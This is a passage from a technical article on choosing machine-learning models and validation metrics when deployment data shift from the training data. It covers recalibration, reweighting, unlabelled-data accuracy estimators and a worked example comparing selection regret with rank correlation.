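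They then varied the strength of a penalty on large weights, in the limit where the numbers of features and training examples both grow in a fixed ratio. The strength that minimised calibration error generally differed from the one that minimised refinement error, and the strength with the lowest total loss was a compromise between them. In one example, with half as many features as training examples and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing the strength by refinement error and then recalibrating lowered the log loss by 2%. In other cases, it lowered the loss by up to 25%.

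When most features were about equally informative, calibration error reached its minimum first as the penalty weakened, which matches the results for image networks. When a few good features were mixed with many poor ones, refinement error usually reached its minimum first. A developer therefore can't get the same benefit simply by training past the point where validation loss is lowest. The theory and all of these experiments assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

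### When post-processing reverses the ranking

Temperature scaling is one of several steps developers apply to a model after training. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) also studies ensembling, which combines the predictions of several networks, and weight averaging, which averages the weights from all epochs of a run so far. Developers usually choose a checkpoint before applying these steps, assuming that the best model before them will also be the best after them.

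The assumption often failed, particularly when many training labels were wrong. The next table gives test error for weight averaging followed by temperature scaling. The two noisy versions of CIFAR-10 have labels from human annotators.

| Dataset | No post-processing | Epoch chosen before post-processing | Epoch chosen after post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
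| CIFAR-10, about 17% of labels wrong | 28.6% | 27.1% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% of labels wrong | 46.8% | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| FMoW satellite images | 43.2% | 42.7% | 39.9% |

Temperature scaling can't change a predicted label, so the whole improvement in error comes from weight averaging. The result is broader than Berta's because averaging also changes the refinement error. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a network keeps learning useful patterns from correctly labelled images even while it memorises wrong labels. Its predictions switched class between epochs about twice as often on mislabelled training images as on the others, so averaging over epochs largely cancels the memorised errors. On the noisiest labels, test error was lowest at about epoch 5 for single networks, but at about epoch 60 for an ensemble of weight-averaged networks.

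Temperature scaling alone can reverse a ranking by log loss. At epoch 50 on FMoW, it reversed the order of a network trained with a constant learning rate and one trained with a gradually falling rate. Ranjan and colleagues recommend scoring every candidate in the form people will use, including any averaging and scaling.

They also tried FMoW's OOD images. With ensembling added, choosing after post-processing lowered the test error from 46.7% to 41.6%. However, they used OOD images for both validation and testing, so the result doesn't show that ID validation data would have led to the same choice.

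### Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop

A validation metric is often also used to decide when to end training. Under patience-based early stopping, training stops once the metric has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. Apicella and colleagues compared early stopping with choosing a checkpoint from a complete run, using two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200) and 26 tabular datasets. They trained networks with log loss, PolyLoss or C-Loss and judged the chosen checkpoint by accuracy, macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels.

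No criterion was best in every case. For networks trained with log loss on tabular data and judged by macro-F1, early stopping reversed the order of the criteria. The table gives the 95th percentile, across runs, of the relative shortfall from the best checkpoint in the complete run.

| Validation criterion | Complete run | Stop after 20 epochs without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
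| C-Loss | 21.8% | 38.7% |
| PolyLoss | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| log loss | 31.2% | 33.5% |

Across 18 combinations of data type, training loss and target metric, validating on the target metric itself gave the smallest shortfall, or tied for it, in 13 combinations with complete runs but only two with early stopping. The worst case was image networks trained with C-Loss and judged by macro-F1, where the shortfall from validating on macro-F1 rose from 3.7% with complete runs to 97.2% with early stopping.

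A likely reason is that metrics based on predicted labels change in steps. The smallest tabular datasets had about 1,000 cases, which left roughly 135 for validation, so one more correct prediction changed accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Such a metric can easily stay flat for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, whereas log loss reflects small changes in every prediction.

Apicella and colleagues didn't test the loss after temperature scaling, so their results neither support nor contradict Berta's method, but they are relevant to how it is used. Despite the title *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues trained to the planned last epoch and chose a checkpoint afterwards. Their gains may not carry over to a developer who uses the same score to decide when to stop training. Saving checkpoints from a complete run avoids this uncertainty.

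### Recalibrating after the data change

The last step of the method fits a temperature on ID data, and that temperature can be wrong for the target. The classic evidence comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which tested image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling calibrated the networks well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but calibration error rose substantially as distortion increased. Ensembles did better on heavily distorted images.

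Temperature scaling can even make predictions worse on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements and simulated a shift by randomly replacing values of its categorical inputs. On the shifted data, the network had a worse Brier score with temperature scaling than without it.

Model B in the previous section's two-model example shows how this can happen. It is underconfident on ID data, but its level of confidence happens to suit the target data. Scaling on ID data would raise s from 1.5 to 2.8, which would lower B's ID log loss from 0.24 to 0.20 but raise its target log loss from 0.50 to 0.57.

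Newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images with simulated cloud cover. At a medium level of cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed one model's expected calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403. Under heavier cloud, scaling increased calibration error but lowered log loss. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images.

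More flexible corrections don't necessarily help under distribution shift. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations. Several calibration methods for these networks fit a separate temperature for each item, but their developers trained and tested them on data from one distribution. The paper reports that they all fail in the same way as ordinary temperature scaling when the target distribution shifts.

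#### Refitting with target labels

A small number of labelled target cases can be enough to estimate the temperature, because it is a single parameter. In the two-model example, refitting model A on the target lowers s from 3 to 1.5 and log loss from 0.550 to 0.472, assuming unlimited labels. In large samples, estimating one parameter from n cases adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, so with 100 labelled patches A's would be about 0.477, still well below B's 0.50.

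The laboratory with the 10% threshold would also benefit from refitting A. Among 10,000 target patches, the refitted model would miss 67 tumours and raise 3,813 false alarms. If each missed tumour counts as nine false alarms, as before, the total is 4,416, compared with 5,579 for A before refitting and 4,573 for B. The laboratory would then have no reason to prefer B, which separates the classes less well.

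Temperature scaling isn't always enough. Label shift multiplies the correct odds by a constant, which adds a constant to the log-odds. Temperature scaling can only multiply the log-odds by a factor, so the developer also has to fit an added constant, as Platt scaling does. Fitting two numbers instead of one doubles the approximate excess loss from estimation to 1/n.

Without target labels, the developer needs stronger assumptions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies the recalibration of language-model judges, sets out the conditions under which reweighted ID data can replace target data under covariate shift. The probability of each label given the input must stay the same, and the ID data must cover every kind of input in the target data. The two-model example violates the first condition, because the same score u corresponds to a chance of tumour closer to 50% at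 the new hospital.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes another method that doesn't need labels. It adjusts the temperature of a foundation model on unlabelled target data until the model's predictions are about as spread out as those of a second model trained for the task. But the paper notes that the second model typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift, so the adjusted confidence could also be too high.

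### Does ID refinement error predict target refinement error?

Refitting the temperature corrects only the chosen model's confidence. If another candidate separates the classes better on the target, a new temperature can't make up the difference. The method therefore works under shift only if the model with the lowest refinement error on ID data also has one of the lowest on the target. Neither Berta and colleagues nor Ranjan and colleagues measured this, and it can't be determined from the experiments by Apicella and colleagues or Ovadia and colleagues.

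There are some reasons to think ranking and calibration can be selected separately. In the Gaussian model, refinement error and the error rate both depend only on the ratio of the score's mean to its standard deviation, and both fall as that ratio rises. A shift that preserves how networks rank by accuracy therefore also preserves how they rank by refinement error, and real networks often show the accuracy trend that this model predicts. Leaving calibration out of the ID score also seems sensible, since Wenzel and colleagues found that calibration error predicted its own OOD value worse than any other metric they tested.

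Shortcut features are the main reason for doubt. In the earlier example with a core feature and a shortcut, the core model's refinement error for log loss is 0.500 on both distributions. The shortcut model's is 0.199 on ID data but 0.611 on the target, even after recalibration reverses its predicted labels there. Choosing by ID refinement error would therefore select the shortcut model, as would choosing by ID accuracy or log loss.

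A researcher with labelled data from both distributions could measure how closely refinement error on ID data tracks refinement error on target data. For each model in a pool, they would fit one temperature on ID data and another on target data, then measure the loss at each temperature on held-out data from the same distribution. They would then calculate the rank correlation between the two losses across models. Comparing this correlation with the one between ID accuracy and target refinement error would show whether the extra fitting is worthwhile under distribution shift.

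## On which data should the metric be computed?

A developer who doubts a score on in-distribution data can keep the metric and compute it on different data. Each of the five main options depends on an assumption about how the target data differs from the training data.

| Validation data | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ID data | The shift keeps the order of the models | Nothing beyond ordinary validation |
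| Labelled data from other domains | The target differs from the training data much as those domains do | Labels from more domains, or several training runs per setting |
| Labelled ID data, reweighted | Covariate shift, with every kind of target input present in the ID data | Unlabelled target data and a noisier score |
| Unlabelled target data | Confidence, or agreement between models, still tracks accuracy | Unlabelled target data and, for some methods, several models |
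| Labelled target data | Later cases resemble the labelled ones | Labelling |

### Leaving out one domain at a time

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. When the training data come from several domains, a developer can use them to imitate the arrival of a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe the procedure, called leave-one-domain-out validation:

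1. Choose one combination of training settings.
2. For each training domain, train a model on all the others.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on the domain it has not seen, and average the results.
4. Repeat this for every combination, then retrain with the best one on all the training domains.

With three training hospitals and 20 combinations, leaving out each hospital in turn takes 61 training runs instead of 20. *OoD-Bench* (2021) cites the extra computation as one reason for not using this method. The method also assumes that the training and target domains come from the same population of domains. If all three training hospitals use the same brand of scanner, leaving one out can't show how well a model performs on scans from another brand.

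Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the method with ordinary ID validation, which pools held-back cases from all the training domains, and with validation on labelled target data. Their testbed, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets and nine training methods. They hid each domain in turn, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each training method and repeated the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary training on the hidden domains.

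| Dataset | Chosen on ID data | Chosen by leaving out domains | Chosen on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

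ID validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points on average, but Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of that gap. Without it, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so with one held out for testing and another for validation, each leave-one-domain-out model trains on a single domain. A model can't learn from one domain that colour is an unreliable guide to the label, which probably explains why leave-one-domain-out validation did so badly on this dataset.

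Colored MNIST also shows a weakness of ID validation. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on ID data, all nine training methods reached a target accuracy between 51.5% and 52.0%. When they chose settings on labelled target data, the range was 57.6% to 70.2%, and IRM did best. Some settings had evidently made IRM rely less on colour, but ID validation did not select them because relying on colour raises ID accuracy.

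Two later papers describe the same problem. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports checkpoints with high validation accuracy that did poorly on the test domain, and attributes this to shortcuts in the validation set. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that in-distribution validation can counteract a training method designed to avoid shortcuts.

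### Why DomainBed and WILDS disagree

On WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that OOD validation worked as well as ID validation or better. For six of the datasets, they tuned ordinary training once on ID validation data and once on OOD validation data. They set aside fixed domains for validation instead of rotating them. On Camelyon17, for example, three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and the fifth the test data.

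| Dataset and target score | Tuned on ID data | Tuned on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam, macro-F1 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| PovertyMap, correlation with wealth in the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon reviews, accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Py150, accuracy in completing method and class names | 67.9% | 67.9% |

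OOD validation never did worse than ID validation, but three of the six results are ties. The gain on Camelyon17 is less than two standard errors if both averages cover ten runs. On that dataset, the settings chosen on OOD data lowered ID accuracy from 98.7% to 93.2%, so ID validation would not favor them.

Koh and colleagues suggest as an explanation that WILDS has many more domains, while DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs. They also point to differences in procedure. The number of domains can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain came from Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals, while Amazon, with thousands of users, and Py150, with thousands of code repositories, showed no gain.

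The validation procedure may matter more. Leave-one-domain-out validation compares settings using models trained on fewer domains than the final model will be. WILDS uses a separate validation domain to evaluate the actual candidates. But a developer with labelled data from a fourth hospital could train on it instead, which might help more than better selection would. Neither study tested that alternative.

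Later results haven't settled the question. Wenzel and colleagues found that held-out OOD data predicted OOD error better than any ID metric. *Wild-Tab* (2023), a benchmark for predicting numbers from tables, found that ordinary training did marginally better with OOD validation on its weather data. But *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tested whether models recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a known shape in a known colour, found that choosing models by ID accuracy usually worked better. Its OOD validation set held only one such combination, which may not have represented the rest. Even with ID validation, there was an average gap of 9.26% between the accuracy of the chosen models and that of models chosen on the test data.

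ID validation remains common partly because it keeps target information out of comparisons between methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses it for that reason but calls better model selection an open research problem. *HAROOD* (2025) reports that most studies of activity recognition from body-worn sensors also use ID validation, and warns that the validation set may not represent the test domain.

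A developer with only one training domain cannot hold out a domain for validation, but can artificially alter the validation images. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that altered images were better than unaltered ID data for choosing among six training approaches. Wenzel and colleagues found that error on corrupted images added almost no information about OOD performance once ID error was known. The two results may differ because the 2024 paper compared methods designed for robustness, while Wenzel and colleagues compared ordinarily fine-tuned networks. Altered images are easy to make, but they only help if the alterations resemble the real shift.

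Choosing among these validation procedures can itself lead to overfitting. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) points out that target results used to develop a selection rule can't also serve as evidence that the rule works elsewhere. Someone who tries several rules on one hospital's data and keeps the best one needs data from another hospital to confirm it.

### Reweighting labelled ID data

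Under covariate shift, ID labels can stand in for target labels if the developer gives more weight to inputs that are more common in the target data. Let p_ID(x) and p_T(x) be the densities of input x on the two distributions, and let the weight be

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_{ID}(x)}.$$

Let q(y|x) be the probability of label y given x, which covariate shift leaves unchanged, and let L(x, y) be a model's loss on one case. For inputs that fall into separate kinds, the expected target loss is

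$$\sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,q(y|x)\,L(x,y)=\sum_{x,y} p_{ID}(x)\,q(y|x)\,w(x)\,L(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{ID}[w(X)\,L(X,Y)].$$

The first step only replaces p_T(x) with p_ID(x)w(x). For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. A developer can therefore multiply each ID validation loss by its weight and average the results to get an unbiased estimate of the target loss. The derivation uses no property of L, so it holds for log loss, the Brier score, the error rate and the laboratory's decision loss at its 10% threshold.

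In the earlier example with pale and dark stains, region A falls from 90% of the ID data to 10% of the target data, so its weight is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Region B has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted losses are

- Model 1: 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 × 1.0 = 0.91
- Model 2: 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.3 = 0.29

These are exactly the target losses, so the reweighted score picks Model 2, whereas the unweighted one favoured Model 1.

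#### What the weights cost

A few heavily weighted cases now determine most of the score, which makes it noisier. If every loss has variance σ² and the weights average 1, the variance of the weighted mean is σ²Σw²/n². An unweighted mean of m cases has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Among 1,000 labelled ID patches, about 900 have a weight of 1/9 and 100 have a weight of 9. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so n_eff is about 123. This means the 1,000 ID labels are worth roughly as much as 123 labels from the target hospital. If dark stains made up 1% of the ID data instead of 10%, the 1,000 labels would be worth only about 12.

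#### When reweighting fails

The ID data have to contain every kind of target input. If the training hospitals had no dark-stained patches, the developer could not use weights to estimate how the models perform on them. The patches would all be from region A, where Model 1 has the lower loss, so the developer would choose the wrong model.

Concept shift is harder to notice. In the Gaussian example, the same score u corresponds to a different probability of a positive label at the new hospital. Reweighting the ID cases by u changes how much each score counts but keeps the ID labels. The model with s = 3 gives the true ID probability for every u, so it has the lowest expected log loss under any weights. After reweighting, we would still choose it over the model with s = 1.5, which is the right choice for the target.

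The developer also has to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell ID inputs from target inputs and converting its odds into weights. If the classifier can separate the two hospitals perfectly, as it might from their stains alone, the inputs don't overlap and the weights are useless. Moderate errors in the weights matter less for ranking than for estimating the loss. In the two-region example, a developer who believed that dark stains made up 50% of the target data instead of 90% would estimate losses of 0.55 and 0.25. Both estimates are too low, but their order is right, as it would be for any estimated share above 12.5%.

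### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Unlabelled target data show which inputs have become common, but not how the labels have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be identified only if assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the target probability of each label given the input. The paper gives an example where the data are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, but the classifier's error differs depending on which is assumed.

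An invented example shows how this affects model choice. Suppose half the patches at the training hospitals contain tumour, and a certain visual feature occurs in 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. At the new hospital, only 14% of the unlabelled patches have that feature. One model predicts tumour for every patch with the feature and normal for the rest, and the other always predicts normal.

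| Assumption | Tumour share at the new hospital | Error of the appearance model | Error of "always normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 21.2% | 10% | 21.2% |
| Label shift | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The appearance model has the lower error under covariate shift, and the model that always predicts normal has the lower error under label shift. More unlabelled patches wouldn't help, because both assumptions fit the 14% perfectly. The developer needs either a few labels or outside knowledge, such as the new hospital's tumour rate.

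### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also proposed a simple way to estimate target accuracy, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It works in four steps:

1. Calibrate the model on ID validation data with temperature scaling.
2. Give each validation case a score, either the model's highest predicted probability or its negative entropy, which is high when the model strongly favours one label.
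3. Find the threshold below which the share of validation cases equals the model's ID error rate.
4. Estimate the target error rate as the share of unlabelled target cases that score below the same threshold.

For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of ID cases and 10% of ID cases have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of target cases fall below 0.7, the method estimates a target accuracy of 75%. The method only requires the number of cases below the threshold to keep matching the number of errors, even if they aren't the same cases.

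Garg and colleagues tested ATC by applying a fixed model to many shifted datasets and comparing its estimated accuracy with its true accuracy. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points, after temperature scaling. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean of the model's highest predicted probability for each case. The importance-weighting method here is a crude version of the one described above, because it groups cases only by the model's confidence. Living-17 contains photographs of 17 groups of living things.

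| Shift | Average confidence | Importance weighting | ATC with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, subgroups absent from training | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |

ATC beat the other two methods on every row, but an 11-point error on new subgroups is too large for most purposes. A new subgroup is like a disease variant that no training hospital had seen, and developers would most want a warning in such cases.

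In the Gaussian example, ATC overestimates accuracy on the target. With two classes, confidence depends only on the distance of u from zero. The ID error rate is 6.7%, and 6.7% of ID cases lie within 0.25 of zero. On the target, 15.3% do, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 84.7%. The true figure is 77.3%, so ATC misses almost half of the fall from the ID accuracy of 93.3%. Garg and colleagues describe a similar overestimate when a core feature takes a narrower range of values on the target.

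They also proved that ATC works in a simple model where only the strength of a shortcut changes. The proof assumes that a core feature separates the classes perfectly and that the classifier gives that feature positive weight. The proof doesn't cover the earlier shortcut model, which was equally confident about every patch, so no threshold could reveal its drop in accuracy.

ATC estimates accuracy, not log loss. In the Gaussian example, it gives the same 84.7% for s = 1.5, 3 and 6, because changing s doesn't change which cases are the least confident. The target log losses for these three values range from 0.472 to 0.868, but ATC would not help the laboratory with the 10% threshold choose among them.

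### Agreement on the line

Another approach measures agreement, which is how often two models predict the same label and can be computed without knowing the true labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured agreement between pairs of neural networks on ID and OOD data and applied the same probit transform as Miller and colleagues. Agreement followed a straight line when accuracy did, with almost the same slope and intercept, but not otherwise.

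This leads to a method they call ALine-S:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on ID data and on unlabelled target data.
3. Fit a straight line to the probits of the agreements, with slope a and intercept b.
4. If the fit is good, estimate each model's target accuracy from Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = aΦ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the published agreement line gives 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and the accuracy line fitted with labels gives 87.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, they give 87.6% and 83.6%. CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six strongly linear shifts where Baek and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the slopes of the two lines.

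When the slope is positive, ALine-S gives the highest estimate to the model with the highest ID accuracy, so the developer would choose the same model using either metric. ALine-S helps with selection through step 4, which tests without target labels whether ID accuracy is likely to rank the models correctly.

A second version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the target. Write z for a probit, acc for accuracy and agr for agreement. For every pair of models 1 and 2, the method assumes

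$$\frac{z(\mathrm{acc}_T^1)+z(\mathrm{acc}_T^2)}{2}=z(\mathrm{agr}_T)+a\left[\frac{z(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}^1)+z(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}^2)}{2}-z(\mathrm{agr}_{ID})\right].$$

Suppose two models each have 95% ID accuracy, they agree on 94% of ID cases and 84% of target cases, and the slope is 0.85. The right-hand side is 0.99 + 0.85 × (1.64 − 1.55), or about 1.07, which corresponds to an average target accuracy of about 86%. With at least three models, these equations can be solved for each model's accuracy separately. A model that disagrees unusually often with the others on the target gets a lower estimate, so this version can change the ranking.

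| Target data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | ALine-D error (points) | ATC error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

On Camelyon17, a developer could have learned from the weak agreement trend not to rely on ID accuracy, without any labels from the new hospital. ATC provides no such signal. Baek and colleagues also found ATC less accurate for models that do badly on OOD data, which is a drawback when comparing good models with bad ones.

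Training many networks takes a lot of compute, but checkpoints from a single run can replace them. With predictions saved every five epochs, ALine-D estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.2 points. On ImageNet-V2, with predictions from every epoch, the error was 3.6 points.

The slopes match only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models, and nobody has shown that they must match for a new shift. Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every network in the pool relied on the same stain shade, they would agree on all patches at both hospitals even as their accuracy fell. Including differently trained models in the pool makes such a failure less likely to go unnoticed.

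### Newer methods and a test of validators

Recent methods use more of the network's internal information. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALSA* that converting logits into probabilities discards useful information. Their method places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of ID validation cases. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a nearby prediction is correct, and cases too far from every anchor get the accuracy of a random guess. The method learns each anchor's position, strength and reach from the ID labels, then estimates target accuracy by averaging the chances of being correct over the unlabelled target cases.

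Liu and colleagues tested two versions, whose anchors lose influence with distance at different rates. The table gives their average errors in percentage points.

| Target data | ATC | ALSA, Gaussian decay | ALSA, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 2.83 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 4.59 | 4.19 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 with image corruptions | 2.28 | 4.18 | 5.09 |
| Amazon reviews, first subgroup | 5.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

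ALSA is much better than ATC on the Amazon reviews but worse on corrupted images. The best version of ALSA also differs between CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, even though both were attempts to repeat the same data collection. A developer without target labels wouldn't know which version to use.

*Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter et al., 2025) chooses a checkpoint without estimating its accuracy. The method runs a few source and target inputs through successive checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it summarises the activations of all layers as one point for the source inputs and one for the target inputs. Early in training, the source and target points tend to move together. The method selects the checkpoint at which they begin to move in opposite directions, on the assumption that further training would improve performance on the source task but worsen it on the target task.

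Guiroy and colleagues report that their method chooses good stopping points with as few as five unlabelled target examples. It improved on established baselines when they pretrained models on ImageNet and used photographs of food, plants and wildlife as targets. The method assumes that target loss falls to a single minimum during training and then rises. It is therefore suited to choosing when to stop one training run, but not to choosing among unrelated models, which have no natural order.

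A broader comparison suggests caution about any new method of this kind. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and a validator is a score used to choose among its checkpoints. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared eight validators on 1,000,000 checkpoints. Two of the three new validators did best in various settings, but in many cases a simple baseline did best.

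### Using labelled target data

Labelled target data make most of these assumptions unnecessary and can be used to compute any metric, including log loss and the loss from decisions made at a chosen threshold. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* argues that labelling a few target cases is usually feasible, and that deploying a model without checking it at all in its new setting is unrealistic.

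Labels used to choose a model can't also provide a fair estimate of its performance. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticises researchers in visual question answering who tuned their models on an OOD test set because the benchmark had no validation set. Their reported results were too high, and the benchmark no longer simulated an unknown shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited this effect by scoring only the final checkpoint of each run, so each method was evaluated on the target data only 20 times.

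Comparing even 20 models on a small sample can inflate the best score. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on 100 cases have a standard error of four points. The best score would average about 87% if the models' errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because all the models are tested on the same cases. The developer would lose nothing by choosing any of these models, but would need fresh labeled cases to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

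## How should one choose a metric in practice?

The choice of a validation metric starts with the decision the model will serve. If people will use only the predicted labels, ID accuracy is a sensible default. If they will use the probabilities, log loss after recalibration is a better starting point. A shortcut feature can make either metric pick the wrong model, so developers should also test the metric on data that have shifted. One way to do this takes seven steps:

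1. Name the target metric, based on what people will do with the model's output. The laboratory that refers patches at a 10% risk of tumour, for example, needs a low decision loss at that threshold.
2. List the plausible shifts, such as a new stain, a new scanner or a lower share of tumours.
3. Gather the candidate models, along with any past models for the same task.
4. Score every model on ID validation data with each metric under consideration. Then score it with the target metric on labelled data that have shifted in one of the ways on the list.
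5. For each ID metric, calculate the selection regret and the rank correlation, and give more weight to the regret.
6. If people will use the probabilities, recalibrate every model on part of the shifted data and repeat the comparison on the rest.
7. Choose a model and confirm its performance on target data that played no part in the earlier steps.

The shifted data might come from a fourth hospital or a later year. A developer who has enough labels for that data can skip comparing metrics and choose a model directly by its score there. Comparing metrics is worth the effort when the same choice will come up again, for example at every retraining or at hospitals that can't supply labels.

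A metric that works for one shift may fail for another, which is why the list in step 2 matters. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 small networks with different settings on each of several biological tasks. They ranked the networks by validation loss and by loss on the deployment data. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting molecular properties, including 0.72 under a deliberately constructed shift. It was only 0.19 for drugs absent from the training data, and 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein-variant tasks.

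In the task with the negative correlation, every variant in the deployment data performed its function better than the best variant in the training data. The best network for the deployment data was four times as wide as the one with the lowest validation loss, and its learning rate was about twice as high. Validation data from the training range could not have shown that a larger network would extrapolate better.

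### Five models as an example

The invented figures below describe five models tested on ID data and on labelled data from another hospital.

| Model | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ID log loss | Shifted log loss | Shifted log loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 82% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| B | 94% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| C | 93% | 79% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
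| D | 91% | 76% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| E | 88% | 72% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

If the target metric is accuracy, ID accuracy ranks the five models in the same order as OOD accuracy, so the rank correlation is 1 and the regret is zero. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so two unrelated orders would have a 1-in-120 chance of agreeing completely.

Suppose instead that people will use the probabilities exactly as the models report them. ID log loss ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, but shifted log loss ranks them C, D, B, E, A. The squared rank differences for A to E are 16, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 26, so

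$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 26}{5\times 24} = -0.30.$$

Choosing by ID log loss means choosing A, which has a shifted loss of 0.80. The best model, C, has a shifted loss of 0.55, so the regret is 0.25. Picking a model at random would give an average loss of 0.64 and a regret of about 0.09, so in this example ID log loss does worse than chance. The negative correlation is weak evidence by itself, because about a third of the possible orderings of five models would give −0.30 or lower. The regret is more informative if the shifted set is large enough to measure the losses of A and C accurately.

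Switching to ID accuracy wouldn't help, since it puts the five models in the same order as ID log loss. The problem is A's confidence. Recalibration on shifted data lowers A's loss by 0.36 but C's by only 0.05, after which all the rankings agree and the regret is zero. A laboratory that can recalibrate at the new hospital should therefore choose A, with a loss of 0.44. One that can't should choose C and accept 0.55. (The same reasoning supports choosing checkpoints by their loss after temperature scaling.)

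### Why regret matters more than correlation

Rank correlation counts mistakes anywhere in the order, whereas regret depends only on which model the metric ranks first. Suppose one metric ranks the five models B, A, C, D, E. Its rank correlation with shifted accuracy is 0.9, but it picks B, whose shifted accuracy is two points lower than A's. Another metric that ranks them A, E, D, C, B has a correlation of zero but picks A, the best model.

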